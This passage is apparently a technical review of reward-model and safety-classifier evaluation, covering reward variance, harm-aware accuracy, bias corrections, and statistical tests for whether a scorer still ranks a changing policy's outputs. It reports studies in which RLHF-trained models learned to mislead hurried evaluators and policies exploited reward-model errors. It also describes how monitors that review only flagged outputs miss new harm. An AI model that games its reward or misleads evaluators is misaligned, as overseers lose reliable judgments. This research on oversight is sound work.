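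The experiments described here scored prompts and other texts written independently of the policy, so they do not show how well a fixed classifier would rank answers from a policy that changes. A new model's answers may contain kinds of harm that no stored prompt resembles.

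## Whether ranking accuracy predicts the policy that training produces

Experiments have repeatedly found that reward models with higher ranking accuracy do not always train better policies, though developers often choose a reward model on that basis. Wen, Lou and colleagues reported in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) that accuracy on a fixed test set did not reliably predict how well the trained policy performed. In another 2024 experiment, which Lamparth and colleagues cite, the reward model with the highest RewardBench score trained the weakest policy.

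### The right order with too little spread

Razin and colleagues argue that accuracy leaves out how far apart the scores are. They define the *reward variance* for a prompt $x$ as the variance of the scores over the answers that the current policy $\pi$ writes:

$$\text{Var}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big)^2\Big].$$

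Suppose a policy writes a bad, a fair and a good answer equally often, with true qualities $u$ of 0, 0.5 and 1. As in the idealised training described earlier, average quality at first rises in proportion to the covariance between reward and quality, which is a product of three factors:

$$\text{Cov}(r,u) = \text{corr}(r,u)\;\sigma_r\;\sigma_u.$$

The correlation depends largely on whether the answers are in the right order. The other two factors are the spread of the rewards, $\sigma_r$, and the spread of true quality, $\sigma_u$.

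| Reward | Bad, fair, good answer | Pairs in the right order | Reward variance | Initial gain in quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | 0, 0.5, 1 | 3 of 3 | 0.17 | 100% |
| Compressed | 0.49, 0.50, 0.51 | 3 of 3 | 0.00007 | 2% |
| Bad and fair swapped | 0.5, 0, 1 | 2 of 3 | 0.17 | 50% |

Training starts 25 times as fast with the reward that misorders a pair as with the compressed one. Multiplying the compressed reward by 50 would remove its disadvantage, so Razin and colleagues put all reward models on the same scale before comparing them. Rescaling does not help a reward model that uses most of its range on answers the policy hardly ever writes, because the common answers still get nearly the same score.

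For language models in general, the time needed to raise the average reward by a set amount provably grows at least as fast as the average reward variance to the power −1/3. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. The bound applies to true quality as well as to the reward model's score. Low variance makes the training gradient small and stops it from growing quickly.

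In a simplified policy with a separate logit for each answer, training can be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward model and fast with a very inaccurate one. With 100 possible answers, for example, a reward model could give the best answer a high score and rank the other 99 in reverse order. It would order only 99 of the 4,950 pairs correctly, or 2%, but a policy that already wrote the best answer fairly often would still train quickly. The best reward model depends on the policy, since this one would be nearly useless for a policy that almost never wrote the best answer.

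The low-variance argument applies less directly to GRPO, because compressing all the rewards equally does not change its updates. Razin and colleagues mostly trained with RLOO, a related algorithm that compares each reward with the average of the others in its group but does not divide by their spread. They used GRPO only to test whether the best reward model depends on the policy.

### Six reward models for one policy

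In their main experiment, Razin and colleagues used the reward model ArmoRM in place of human judgement and trained five reward models on its preferences. For some prompts, the training pairs came from the starting policy, a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, and for the rest, from UltraFeedback, a public collection of answers by other models. A sixth reward model was ArmoRM with its scores moved closer together but kept in the same order.

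The table's last column ranks the six by how much ArmoRM's score for the policy rose in one pass through the prompts. The order follows from the paper's reported rank correlations.

| Training prompts with on-policy pairs | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% | 3rd |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% | 2nd |
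| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% | 1st |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% | 4th |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% | 6th |
| Compressed ArmoRM | 0.111 | 100% | 100% | 5th |

Across all six, the gain had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback answers. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

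The negative correlation for on-policy accuracy comes from the compressed ArmoRM, an artificial case. The other five reward models rank in the same order by on-policy accuracy as by variance, so the experiment cannot separate the two properties among them. Both properties have a rank correlation of 0.6 with the gain among these five, compared with −0.3 for accuracy on UltraFeedback answers. Five reward models are too few for firm conclusions, but accuracy on the policy's own answers predicted the gain much better than accuracy on other models' answers.

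Variance mattered most early in training. For the first couple of passes, training the policy on some of the trained reward models raised its ArmoRM score faster than training on ArmoRM directly. With longer training, the gains from these reward models levelled off sooner and could reverse as the policy exploited their errors. This was especially likely with reward models that were accurate on UltraFeedback answers but not on the policy's.

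High variance does not make up for poor ranking either. Razin and colleagues also trained several policies with four public reward models. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest rise in its own score, but it was inaccurate, so true reward did not rise to match. The most accurate of the four did not always give the best training results, even when they measured accuracy on the policy's own answers.

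### Ranking errors that do little harm

A misordered pair can also have little effect on training, or even help it. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with five possible answers. The best has a reward of 1 and a probability of 5%. A mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 50%, and three bad ones each have a reward of −1 and a probability of 15%.

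The average reward is 0. The push on an answer's logit is its probability times its advantage (here, its reward minus the average), which gives 0.05 for the best answer and 0.4 for the mediocre one. The mediocre answer gains so quickly that the best answer's probability falls at first, and training can stall there for a long time. A less accurate reward trains a better policy here. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, only the best answer has a positive advantage, and the policy moves straight towards it.

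The same effect appeared when Shang and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to satisfy two formatting constraints at once. When each constraint earned half a point, the policy could stop improving after learning only the easier one. Rewarding only answers that met both constraints led the policy to learn both in about half the runs, but in the others it learned neither. When the two constraints were about equally easy at the start, both rewards tended to work well.

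Answers that score below the policy's average generally lose probability, so their order matters less. *Harm-aware accuracy* uses this fact. For a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$, the pair counts as correct if

$$r(x,y^-) < \max\big\{\,r(x,y^+),\ \bar V(x)\,\big\},$$

where $\bar V(x)$ is the average reward of ten answers from the starting policy. A wrongly ordered pair is forgiven if the rejected answer scores below that average. The measure does not otherwise weight errors by how much harm they do. A variant that also weighted pairs by how likely the policy was to write them did not help consistently.

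Shang and colleagues trained four small language models with 13 reward models each, again with ArmoRM as the true reward. The table shows the rank correlation, calculated from their published scores, between each accuracy measure and the gain in true reward. The figures in brackets show how much of the best available gain a developer would lose by choosing the most accurate reward model.

| Policy | Accuracy, training prompts | Harm-aware accuracy, training prompts | Accuracy, RewardBench 2 |
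|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.14 (26%) | 0.29 (0%) | −0.24 (28%) |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.11 (18%) | 0.40 (0%) | −0.40 (24%) |
| OLMo 2 1B | −0.21 (16%) | −0.18 (22%) | −0.89 (25%) |
| Qwen3 1.7B base | 0.34 (3%) | 0.34 (3%) | 0.18 (6%) |

Harm-aware accuracy predicts the gain somewhat better than ordinary accuracy for the two Llama models. For the Qwen model the two measures are almost identical, because an untuned model's average answer scores so low that hardly any errors are excused. For all four policies, accuracy on RewardBench 2 predicts the gain worse than accuracy on the training prompts does. Shang and colleagues acknowledge that even their improved measure can correlate weakly or negatively with the outcome, and they call robust evaluation an open problem.

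These correlations are also very uncertain. With 13 reward models, a measure unrelated to the outcome would produce a rank correlation beyond about ±0.56 by chance one time in twenty. Only the −0.89 correlation is outside that range.

The correlations also depend on which model serves as the true reward. In another set of runs with the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, Shang and colleagues replaced ArmoRM with a Skywork reward model. By the same calculation, the correlation was 0.76 for ordinary accuracy on the training prompts and 0.89 for harm-aware accuracy. Five of the 13 reward models in these runs belonged to the same Skywork series as the new true reward. These five agreed with it more than most of the others did, and the policies trained with them scored highly under it, which accounts for much of the correlation.

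The effect of training with a reward model can depend heavily on the policy. InternLM2-1.8B-Reward ranked sixth of the 13 reward models, ordering 82.8% of the pairs on the training prompts correctly. It produced the largest gain of all for OLMo and the smallest for the larger Llama model, and it made the smaller Llama model and Qwen much worse than before training. Its accuracy was the same in all four cases because Shang and colleagues measured it on UltraFeedback answers to the training prompts. The experiment therefore doesn't test accuracy on the policy's own outputs.

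### Better prediction for best-of-n

Best-of-n sampling uses only the order of the scores, so the objection about spread does not apply to it. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for this method.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) reports a strong correlation between benchmark scores and results in best-of-n sampling. The benchmark's four-answer format is close to best-of-four sampling. For PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm, the paper describes the scores only as a helpful signal.

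They also found that a PPO-trained policy can do much worse if its reward model comes from a different family of language models. They therefore advise against simply taking the reward model at the top of the leaderboard. One possible explanation, from Razin and colleagues' theory, is that a reward model can separate one policy's answers well and another's poorly.

One part of RewardBench 2 measures the spacing between scores. It uses questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, and checks whether the score gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. Shang and colleagues left this part out and relabelled the rest with ArmoRM's preferences, so their negative correlations do not directly contradict Malik and colleagues' finding.

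### What no fixed test set can detect

Lamparth and colleagues prove a more general limit. When a developer corrects a reward model's bias towards one feature, such as length, the correction may remove the bias, shift it to another feature such as a confident tone, or go too far and lower true quality. The developer cannot distinguish these outcomes using any score computed on a fixed set of answers, even if they know the true reward of every answer in the set. This limit applies to ranking accuracy, calibration and win rates.

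The proof changes only the starting policy and keeps the test set, both versions of the reward, and the true reward fixed. Every score on the test set therefore stays the same. The trained policy changes because, under a penalty for distance from the starting policy, the optimal policy multiplies the starting policy's probabilities by $\exp(r/\beta)$.

A small case shows how this works. Suppose quality, length and confidence follow bell curves among the starting policy's answers, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and $\beta$ is 1. The average of any feature $\phi$ after training is then

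$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{trained}}[\phi] = \text{Cov}(r,\phi),$$

with the covariance taken over the starting policy's answers. The original reward is quality plus length, and the corrected one is quality alone. Removing length from the reward changes average quality by −Cov(length, quality) and average confidence by −Cov(length, confidence). If each covariance is either zero or 0.5 in size, and confidence is unrelated to quality, four starting policies give four different results:

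| Longer answers from the starting policy are | Change in quality | Change in confidence | Result of the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse, equally confident | +0.5 | 0 | Bias removed |
| Worse, less confident | +0.5 | +0.5 | Better answers, but a new bias |
| Better, less confident | −0.5 | +0.5 | Bias relocated |
| Better, equally confident | −0.5 | 0 | Overcorrection |

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that a developer can distinguish these four outcomes by sampling from the policies trained with and without the correction, then measuring the average true reward and the averages of the other features. This follows almost directly from the definitions, since these averages define the outcomes. The method detects shifts only in features the developer has chosen to measure, and it still requires a trustworthy measure of quality.

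They tested the idea by training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO and a Skywork reward model, subtracting a penalty $\lambda$ for every 100 tokens. They ran four seeds at each of three penalties:

| Measure | Result as $\lambda$ rose from 0 to 8 |
|---|---|
| Average length | 204 → 170 tokens |
| Stated confidence | 0.80 → 0.84 |
| AUROC of confidence for correct answers | 0.72 → 0.65 |
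| Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions | 56% → 41% |
| Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test | No change |

Without the penalty, TriviaQA accuracy, stated confidence and the AUROC of that confidence stayed at the untrained model's levels, so the penalty caused the damage. A developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have called the correction a success. Sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) did not change significantly.

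The cause of the damage is less certain than the damage itself. Lamparth and colleagues interpret the result as pressure moving from length to confidence. But a policy trained to write less may leave out reasoning or caveats that helped it answer open questions, and that alone could lower accuracy.

Published corrections can have mixed effects too. When Lamparth and colleagues applied the length correction described earlier to best-of-n sampling, a length-adjusted win rate fell for two reward models and rose for two others. Accuracy on grade-school maths problems fell by 3.6 points for one reward model. They also surveyed 30 published works on such corrections, and none reported enough to establish that a bias had been removed rather than shifted elsewhere.

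### Order measured on the policy's own answers

Much of this evidence, including Shang and colleagues' correlations and Lamparth and colleagues' impossibility proof, is evidence against accuracy measured on answers that the trained policy did not write. Labelling a sample of the policy's own answers gives a developer information that no fixed benchmark contains. In the bell-curve example, the developer could calculate all four changes in quality from the starting policy's labelled answers alone, because the covariances come from those answers.

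On-policy accuracy is still not enough by itself to predict how good the trained policy will be. The compressed ArmoRM ordered every pair of the policy's answers correctly but finished fifth of six. In the overcorrected case of the bell-curve example, the corrected reward equals true quality, so its ranking is perfect, yet the trained policy is worse than before the correction. Removing length reduced the variance of the reward from 3 to 1, so with the same distance penalty the policy moved less far towards good answers. Scaling up the corrected reward would restore the lost quality, but ranking accuracy is the same at every scale, so it would not show that scaling is needed.

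The covariance between reward and quality reflects both ranking errors and a narrow spread of scores. It is zero if the scores are unrelated to quality, however widely they are spread, and small if the order is perfect but the scores hardly differ. For training with GRPO, the correlation between reward and quality within each prompt matters more than the spread of the rewards.

A covariance measured before training predicts only the early updates. Later updates use different answers because the policy has changed, and the reward model may rank those answers less accurately. Razin and colleagues' on-policy accuracies and Shang and colleagues' harm-aware scores use only the starting policy, so they can't show this change. To find out whether falling on-policy accuracy predicts a worse final policy, researchers would have to measure accuracy repeatedly during many training runs with different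 reward models.

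## How an oversight pipeline can test for lost ranking

A developer has to label some of the current policy's outputs to find out whether a scorer still ranks them correctly. The full routine has five steps: deciding when to test, drawing a sample, getting trustworthy labels, checking the level and order of the scores, and responding to the result. Researchers have tested several of these steps separately, some of them only outside language modelling. Nobody seems to have published a test of the whole routine on a reward model or safety classifier.

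### When to test

Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, studied a similar problem in design. Chemists and machine-learning engineers often use a model to predict how good a candidate is, because testing every candidate by experiment would cost too much. Ma and Zhao audit such a model against real experiments and give it a licence if it passes. The licence covers one trained model and one distribution of candidates, and it lapses when either changes.

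A test of a reward model or safety classifier covers only one version of the scorer and one policy's outputs. A developer should repeat it at each policy checkpoint whose training or release depends on the scores, after each update to the scorer, and when users start sending different kinds of prompts. Between tests, quick checks, such as counting false alarms on stored harmless prompts, can detect a shifted threshold.

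A scorer also needs a new test after it is retrained, even with the same procedure. Ma and Zhao fitted the same simple linear model twice with the same procedure. Each version substantially overrated about 25% of randomly chosen candidates. But when each version selected the candidate it scored highest out of 1,000, one never selected an overrated candidate and the other always did.

The expiry rule is a precaution, since an old licence can remain valid for a while. In one experiment, Ma and Zhao gradually shifted the candidates towards weaker designs. The old licences' guarantee first failed when the old and new distributions differed by about 20%. A new audit, which took 120 real evaluations like the original, restored the guarantee in all 48 cases. A developer usually can't measure how far a distribution has drifted, so repeating the audit is safer than guessing whether the old licence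 still holds.

### What to sample

The sample has to come from the current policy, not from an older policy whose labels are reweighted toward the outputs that the new policy is likely to write. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) tested this kind of reweighting on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models. It used five policies: Llama 3.3 70B, the same model with a different random seed, the same model with a different system prompt, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and a policy that deliberately gave confusing, unhelpful answers. GPT-4.1 nano scored every answer, and GPT-5, which cost about 16 times as much, supplied the reference labels.

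Reweighting stored answers from the first policy ordered pairs of policies correctly only 47% of the time, no better than guessing. Using fresh answers from each policy ordered them correctly 94% of the time. The first policy had rarely produced the kinds of answers typical of the others, and the probability estimates used to compute the weights were also unreliable.

The sample a test needs depends on how the developer uses the score. For GRPO and best-of-n sampling, the test needs at least two answers per prompt. For a safety filter, the test needs a sample drawn from everything the filter scores, including outputs that pass.

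Rare harm makes the filter's sample expensive. Suppose a classifier scores a million outputs, of which 1,000 are harmful. A random 10,000 would contain about ten harmful outputs. A developer can find more by dividing the outputs into score bands and labelling a larger share of the high-scoring ones:

| Score band | Outputs | Harmful | Labelled | Harmful outputs found, on average | Outputs each label stands for |
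|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2,000 | 600 | 1,000 | 300 | 2 |
| Middle | 48,000 | 300 | 1,000 | 6.25 | 48 |
| Lowest | 950,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 950 |

About 98% of the harmful outputs in this sample come from the flagged band, although the classifier really flags only 60% of harmful outputs. The developer corrects for this by giving each labelled output a weight $w_i$, which is 1 divided by its chance of being in the sample:

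$$\text{detection rate} = \frac{\sum_{\text{labelled and flagged}} w_i\,y_i}{\sum_{\text{labelled}} w_i\,y_i}.$$

On average, the weighted counts are 600, 300 and 100, which gives the correct 60%. The other statistics use the same weights. In AUROC, the pair of outputs $i$ and $j$ has weight $w_i w_j$.

The lowest band is still a weak point. Nine times in ten, the 1,000 labels there include no harmful output, and the estimated detection rate is about 67%. If they include one, it stands for 950 harmful outputs, and the estimate drops to about 32%. Finding none is also weak evidence that the band is safe, because the 95% upper confidence limit is still about 2,850 harmful outputs, nearly three times as many as the whole million contains.

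A developer can estimate the total number of harmful outputs most precisely by dividing the labels in proportion to $N_b\sqrt{p_b(1-p_b)}$, where band $b$ has $N_b$ outputs and a harmful share of $p_b$. Of 3,000 labels, about 190 would go to the flagged band, 790 to the middle band and 2,020, or two-thirds, to the lowest band, which holds the outputs that the classifier rates safest. The standard error of the estimated total would be about 260, compared with 330 for equal numbers of labels in each band and 580 for a simple random sample.

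The harmful shares are unknown at first. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2027), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, estimate the equivalent quantities from a pilot round of random labels and give every output at least a minimum chance of selection. A second classifier or user reports could help divide the lowest band further, so that suspicious outputs within it get more labels. This suggestion is an inference, and it would help only if the second signal catches harm that the first classifier misses.

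Many review teams label only what the classifier flags, so they never see its misses. Suppose the policy in the example learns a subtler kind of harm and writes 1,000 more harmful outputs, all in the lowest band. The classifier now catches only 30% of harmful outputs instead of 60%. But the flagged band has not changed, so reviewers who look only there will not notice the drop.

### Labels that the policy has learned to influence

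The reference labels can also get worse as the policy changes. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge answers a model gave before and after reinforcement learning. The evaluators had three minutes to check an answer about a long passage, or ten minutes to check a program, and did not know which version of the model had written it. Wen and colleagues compared the evaluators' verdicts with answer keys that people had written without time limits, or with full sets of software tests.

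Training made the evaluators approve more answers, but the answers were hardly more correct. The evaluators' error rate rose in all three experiments. On questions about passages, it rose from 42.9% to 58.5% with a reward model built for the task, and from 40.8% to 48.2% with a general one. On programs, it rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. In the first experiment, the share of wrong answers that evaluators approved rose from 41.0% to 65.1%.

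Errors like these can hide a scorer's failure. Suppose the scorer gives high scores to persuasive answers, whether or not they are correct, and hurried evaluators approve the same answers. Measured against the evaluators' labels, the scorer could have an AUROC close to 1 and the right average score, even though its true AUROC is 0.5.

A developer can check whether hurried labels have become less accurate by rejudging a random part of the labelled sample with more time, better tools or an answer key. If the hurried and careful labels differ more than at the last checkpoint, the hurried labels need correcting or replacing. Wen and colleagues' results support the need for such a check, but their study did not test it as a remedy. Evaluators also should not see the score, since it might influence them.

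The scorer's own predictions can't serve as labels. Ma and Zhao construct a case in which a procedure that treats a model's predictions as measurements certifies the worse of two candidates with certainty, without running any experiments.

### Testing the level

Landesberg and Narayan first fit a function $f$ that converts the judge's scores into expected labels, using labelled answers from one policy. A reward model also needs this step before anyone can test its level, because its raw scores have no fixed zero. For each new policy, they then label a small sample and test whether the mean residual, label minus converted score, is zero. With weights for unequal sampling and $N$ outputs in total, the estimate is

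$$\hat d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{labelled}} w_i\,\big(y_i - f(s_i)\big).$$

Landesberg and Narayan fitted $f$ on the first policy in their benchmark and tested it on the other four. The copy with a different seed, the copy with a different system prompt and the larger model all passed. The unhelpful policy failed with a mean residual of −0.31, so its converted scores were on average 0.31 too high on a scale from 0 to 1. They report that this error did not change the policy's rank among the five. They still recommend against quoting its average score, and suggest recalibrating on its own labelled answers or relying only on reference labels.

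A smaller problem also appeared when GPT-4o mini judged its own programs. The mean residual was −0.065, so the model rated them too highly on average.

They suggest 50 to 200 labels per policy. If the residuals have a standard deviation of 0.41, as they do for the calibrated scorer in the earlier example, 100 labels give a standard error of 0.04. The test would detect an error of 0.12 in the average about 80% of the time, but would usually miss an error of 0.05. The result should therefore include a confidence interval as well as a pass or fail.

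Landesberg and Narayan state that the test "does not rule out conditional miscalibration within subgroups or at tails". For stronger assurance, they propose checking the residuals within each of ten score bands, which can reveal errors that cancel out in the average. Their benchmark tests only the average, and its reference labels come from GPT-5 rather than people.

Another common way to correct a judge's average is to measure its error rates once and apply them to every policy. Let $s_0$ be the share of successes that the judge recognised in the original labelled sample, and $t_0$ the share of failures. If the true rates for a new policy are $s^*$ and $t^*$ and the policy really succeeds at a rate $\theta$, Ameur and colleagues show that the corrected success rate is off by

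$$\frac{\theta\,(s^*-s_0) + (1-\theta)\,(t_0-t^*)}{s_0+t_0-1}.$$

Suppose $s_0$ and $t_0$ are both 0.85. Agent A succeeds on 60% of its tasks, but it works in long sequences of steps that are hard for the judge to assess, so the judge labels only 65% of its successes correctly and its corrected rate is 43%. Agent B succeeds on 50%, and the judge's original error rates hold for it, so its corrected rate is 50% and it ranks above A despite being the worse agent.

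Such differences in error rates may be large. In an earlier analysis cited by Ameur and colleagues, three judges of web-browsing agents recognised 84% to 88% of successes among the shortest runs but only 18% to 48% among the longest. In Ameur and colleagues' own simulations with four agents, correcting with fixed error rates never put the agents in the right order in 250 attempts, and the largest bias was 0.245. Labelling a random sample of each agent's own runs reduced the largest bias to below 0.003. These simulations are partly artificial, and the researchers say the method still needs testing with live agents and judges.

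### Testing the order

The labels from the level test can also reveal many ranking failures. The shuffled scorer from the earlier example gives scores from 0.1 to 0.9, but half the outputs at every score are harmful. With 100 random labels, its mean residual is close to zero, so it nearly always passes the level test. But the calibration slope from the same labels is near 0 instead of 1, with a standard error of about 0.18. The residuals are about +0.4 at the lowest score and −0.4 at the highest, each with a standard error of 0.11.

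A developer should therefore compute the slope and the residuals by score band every time. These calculations follow from standard statistics, but the studies described here do not test them as alarms for a real change of policy. The developer should compare the slope with its value on the previous policy, because many scorers never had a slope of 1.

The developer also needs a metric that matches how the score is used. For GRPO, for example, this is within-prompt ranking accuracy. For a filter, it is the *tail detection rate* (the true-positive rate at the filter's threshold) for each type of harm.

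A developer can adapt one of Ma and Zhao's audits to best-of-n sampling. They let the model pick a winner from a pool of candidates, draw one fresh candidate, and run real experiments on both. The share of rounds in which the fresh candidate is clearly better measures how badly the model selects. With 120 rounds, this share had a rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.94 with the quality lost through the model's selections. The correlation for R², the usual measure of predictive accuracy, was as low as 0.33.

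For a language model, the test would compare the winner with a fresh answer to the same prompt. If the scorer picks the winner from 16 answers and there are no ties, the fresh answer will be better one time in 17 (about 6%) when the scorer is perfect and half the time when it is useless. Labelling both answers for 120 prompts would measure this share with a standard error of about 4 percentage points. This version is untested.

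Auditing the winners also takes fewer experiments than auditing random candidates if the aim is to limit how often selection fails. About 300 winners with no failures are enough to certify a failure rate of at most 1% with 95% confidence. Ma and Zhao prove that auditing random candidates can take more experiments as the pool grows, because selection favors errors that are rare in a random sample.

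They also argue that an overall rank correlation can miss important changes. When they changed the target from accuracy on one image dataset to accuracy on two others, the model's correlation with the truth and the quality of its top choices both barely changed, so this case does not show that rank correlation can miss a real loss.

### Testing a scorer before the policy changes

In *Reward Auditor*, Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested how well a reward model handles altered text. They made ten kinds of change to pairs of answers and their prompts. Five altered the prompts, for example by adding typing errors or an irrelevant web link, and five altered the answers, for example by substituting synonyms, adding length or translating them. For each pair, they compared the reward model's Bradley-Terry probability for the preferred answer before and after the change.

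If a change has no systematic effect, each difference is as likely to be positive as negative. Zang and colleagues therefore flip the signs of the differences at random many times and count how often the result is as extreme as the observed one. They also adjust for running many tests at once. By their count, 21 of 26 reward models failed, and changes to the answers did more damage than changes to the prompts.

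They then trained policies on ten of the reward models, five with few weaknesses and five with many. Policies whose reward models had more weaknesses did worse when the training text contained similar changes. The rank correlation was −0.88, although choosing reward models from the two extremes tends to inflate it.

The audit measures confidence, which can fall without any change in ranking. To test the ranking, a developer can count the pairs that change from right to wrong and from wrong to right. Suppose that among 400 pairs, 40 change from right to wrong and 20 from wrong to right. If the alteration had no effect on ranking, a split this uneven would occur about 1% of the time. Accuracy has dropped by 5 points, a difference that could be due to chance if the two accuracies came from separate samples of 400 pairs.

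Such an audit can show in advance which changes a scorer handles badly. It can't replace a test on the policy's own outputs, which may change in ways that nobody thought to imitate.

### How many labels the tests need

Hanley and McNeil's formula gives the standard error of an AUROC of $A$, measured on $n_1$ positive and $n_0$ negative outputs:

$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{A(1-A) + (n_1-1)(Q_1-A^2) + (n_0-1)(Q_2-A^2)}{n_1 n_0}, \qquad Q_1=\frac{A}{2-A}, \quad Q_2=\frac{2A^2}{1+A}.$$

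$Q_1$ is the chance that two random positives both score above one random negative, and $Q_2$ is the chance that one random positive scores above two random negatives. *Confidence intervals for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve* (2018) derives the variance of the area from these two quantities. The simple expressions for $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ assume a typical shape for the scores. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 1* compares the formula, on 40 sets of drug-screening results, with a method that uses the actual scores. The two agreed closely, except in two sets with only eight and sixteen positives.

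For an AUROC of 0.80, the standard error is about 0.045 with 50 positives and 50 negatives, and about 0.022 with 200 of each. In a random sample of 10,000 outputs with only ten positives, the standard error is 0.084, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.63 to 0.97. A hundred labels split evenly between the classes would give a better estimate than these 10,000, but a developer can't choose outputs by their labels before labelling them. Sampling by score band comes closer to an even split, though the unequal weights add some error.

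Detecting a fall takes more labels than estimating a single value, because both the old and the new figure are uncertain. The next table gives the labels needed to detect some falls 80% of the time, at the usual 5% significance level:

| Measure | Fall to detect | Needed from each policy |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.80 to 0.70 | 185 positives and 185 negatives |
| AUROC | 0.80 to 0.75 | 680 positives and 680 negatives |
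| Within-prompt ranking accuracy | 70% to 60% | 350 prompts, with one pair of answers each |
| Tail detection rate | 80% to 70% | 290 harmful outputs |

The last two rows use the standard error of a proportion, $\sqrt{P(1-P)/n}$, which *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models* applies to detection rates. Here $n$ counts only the harmful outputs, so labelling more harmless ones doesn't reduce the standard error.

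Comparing two scorers on the same outputs takes fewer labels than comparing them on separate outputs, because their errors tend to be correlated. Emir, Can and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size and power analysis for ROC AUC differences in diagnostic tests*, calculated that detecting a difference between AUCs of 0.80 and 0.90 takes 36 to 142 cases of each class, and that detecting a difference between 0.80 and 0.82 takes 909 to 3,709. The lower figures apply when the two sets of scores are continuous and strongly correlated, as scores from an old scorer and its updated version would probably be.

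All these figures assume independent outputs. Ten answers to one prompt carry less information than ten answers to different prompts. Ameur and colleagues simulated eight equally good systems on 400 software tasks from 40 projects. They falsely found a difference in 18.8% of simulations when they treated the tasks as independent, and in 3.5% when they treated each project as a unit.

### Looking at the data repeatedly

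A developer who tests ten checkpoints at the 5% level has about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm, even if nothing is wrong. Testing each at the 0.5% level keeps that chance below 5%, but the developer then needs about 70% more labels for the same power.

Checking a growing sample after every new label causes the same problem. In 200 simulations, Ameur and colleagues recalculated an ordinary 95% interval after each of up to 3,000 agent runs. The interval contained the true value at every check in only 53.5% of the simulations. A *confidence sequence*, a wider interval designed to be valid at all checks together, contained it at every check in 99.5%. A developer using a confidence sequence can stop labelling as soon as the answer is clear. The guarantee applies only while the policy stays fixed, so each new checkpoint needs a new sequence.

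### Alarms that use no labels

Many monitoring systems check for unusual inputs or changes in the distribution of scores. These checks need few resources and can run all the time, but they can't show whether the scorer still ranks outputs correctly. Suppose a policy starts writing in a new style and the scorer gives these outputs low harm scores. The outputs and scores would be the same whether the new style was harmless or concealed harm, so an alarm that uses only the outputs and scores would behave the same way in both cases.

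Methods that estimate accuracy without new labels rely instead on assumptions about what has changed. Moreo proves that calibrating a classifier, estimating how common a class is and predicting the classifier's accuracy are equivalent problems, in that a perfect solution to one would solve the other two. The usual methods for all three assume either label shift or covariate shift. A policy that learns a subtler kind of harm violates the label-shift assumption. Covariate shift may still hold, but the old labels contain little information about outputs unlike any that people have labelled.

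In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) built one of the more careful alarms that need no labels for new data, for models that make predictions from tables. The alarm briefly retrains part of the model to change its predictions on a new batch while staying correct on old labelled examples. It goes off if the model can do both easily, because the new batch then probably differs from the old data. On 14 datasets, the method detected harmful changes at least as well as competing methods and raised fewer false alarms about harmless ones.

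However, the proof that it detects a change covers only very large changes, and its main condition did not hold on any of the ten datasets that Nguyen and colleagues checked. The limit on false alarms applies only when the data have not changed at all, so a harmless change can still trigger an alarm. Such an alarm is useful for deciding when to label a new sample early.

### Responding to the result

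Before looking at the labels, a developer should decide how large an error in the average is acceptable and how good the ranking has to be. The scorer passes a test if the whole confidence interval is within the acceptable limit, and fails if the whole interval is outside it. If the interval includes values on both sides of the limit, the developer needs more labels and shouldn't treat the scorer as having passed.

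When only the level is wrong, the remedy is to refit the conversion from scores to labels on the current policy's outputs and reset any thresholds. Adding the mean residual to every score is quicker, but it corrects only the average, as Landesberg and Narayan note. The developer should check the result on labels not used in the refit.

When the scorer seems to rank outputs in the wrong order, the developer should first use matched pairs to check whether the only change is that the policy's outputs have become more alike. Even if it is, the developer now needs a better scorer for the task.

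Lin and colleagues have the most direct evidence that new labels can preserve ranking while a policy trains. In the run with updated records, they tested a total of about 100 of the current policy's highest-scoring proposals over three rounds, after steps 16, 40 and 64. With a fourth update later, the judge ordered proposals for the same task correctly 61% to 69% of the time throughout 128 steps of training.

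When Lin and colleagues ran the same number of experiments on randomly chosen proposals from the current policy rather than high-scoring ones, the final policy's average improvement on one group of tasks was 10.8 units instead of 17.1. Their explanation is that high-scoring proposals include the overrated ones that training is about to reinforce.

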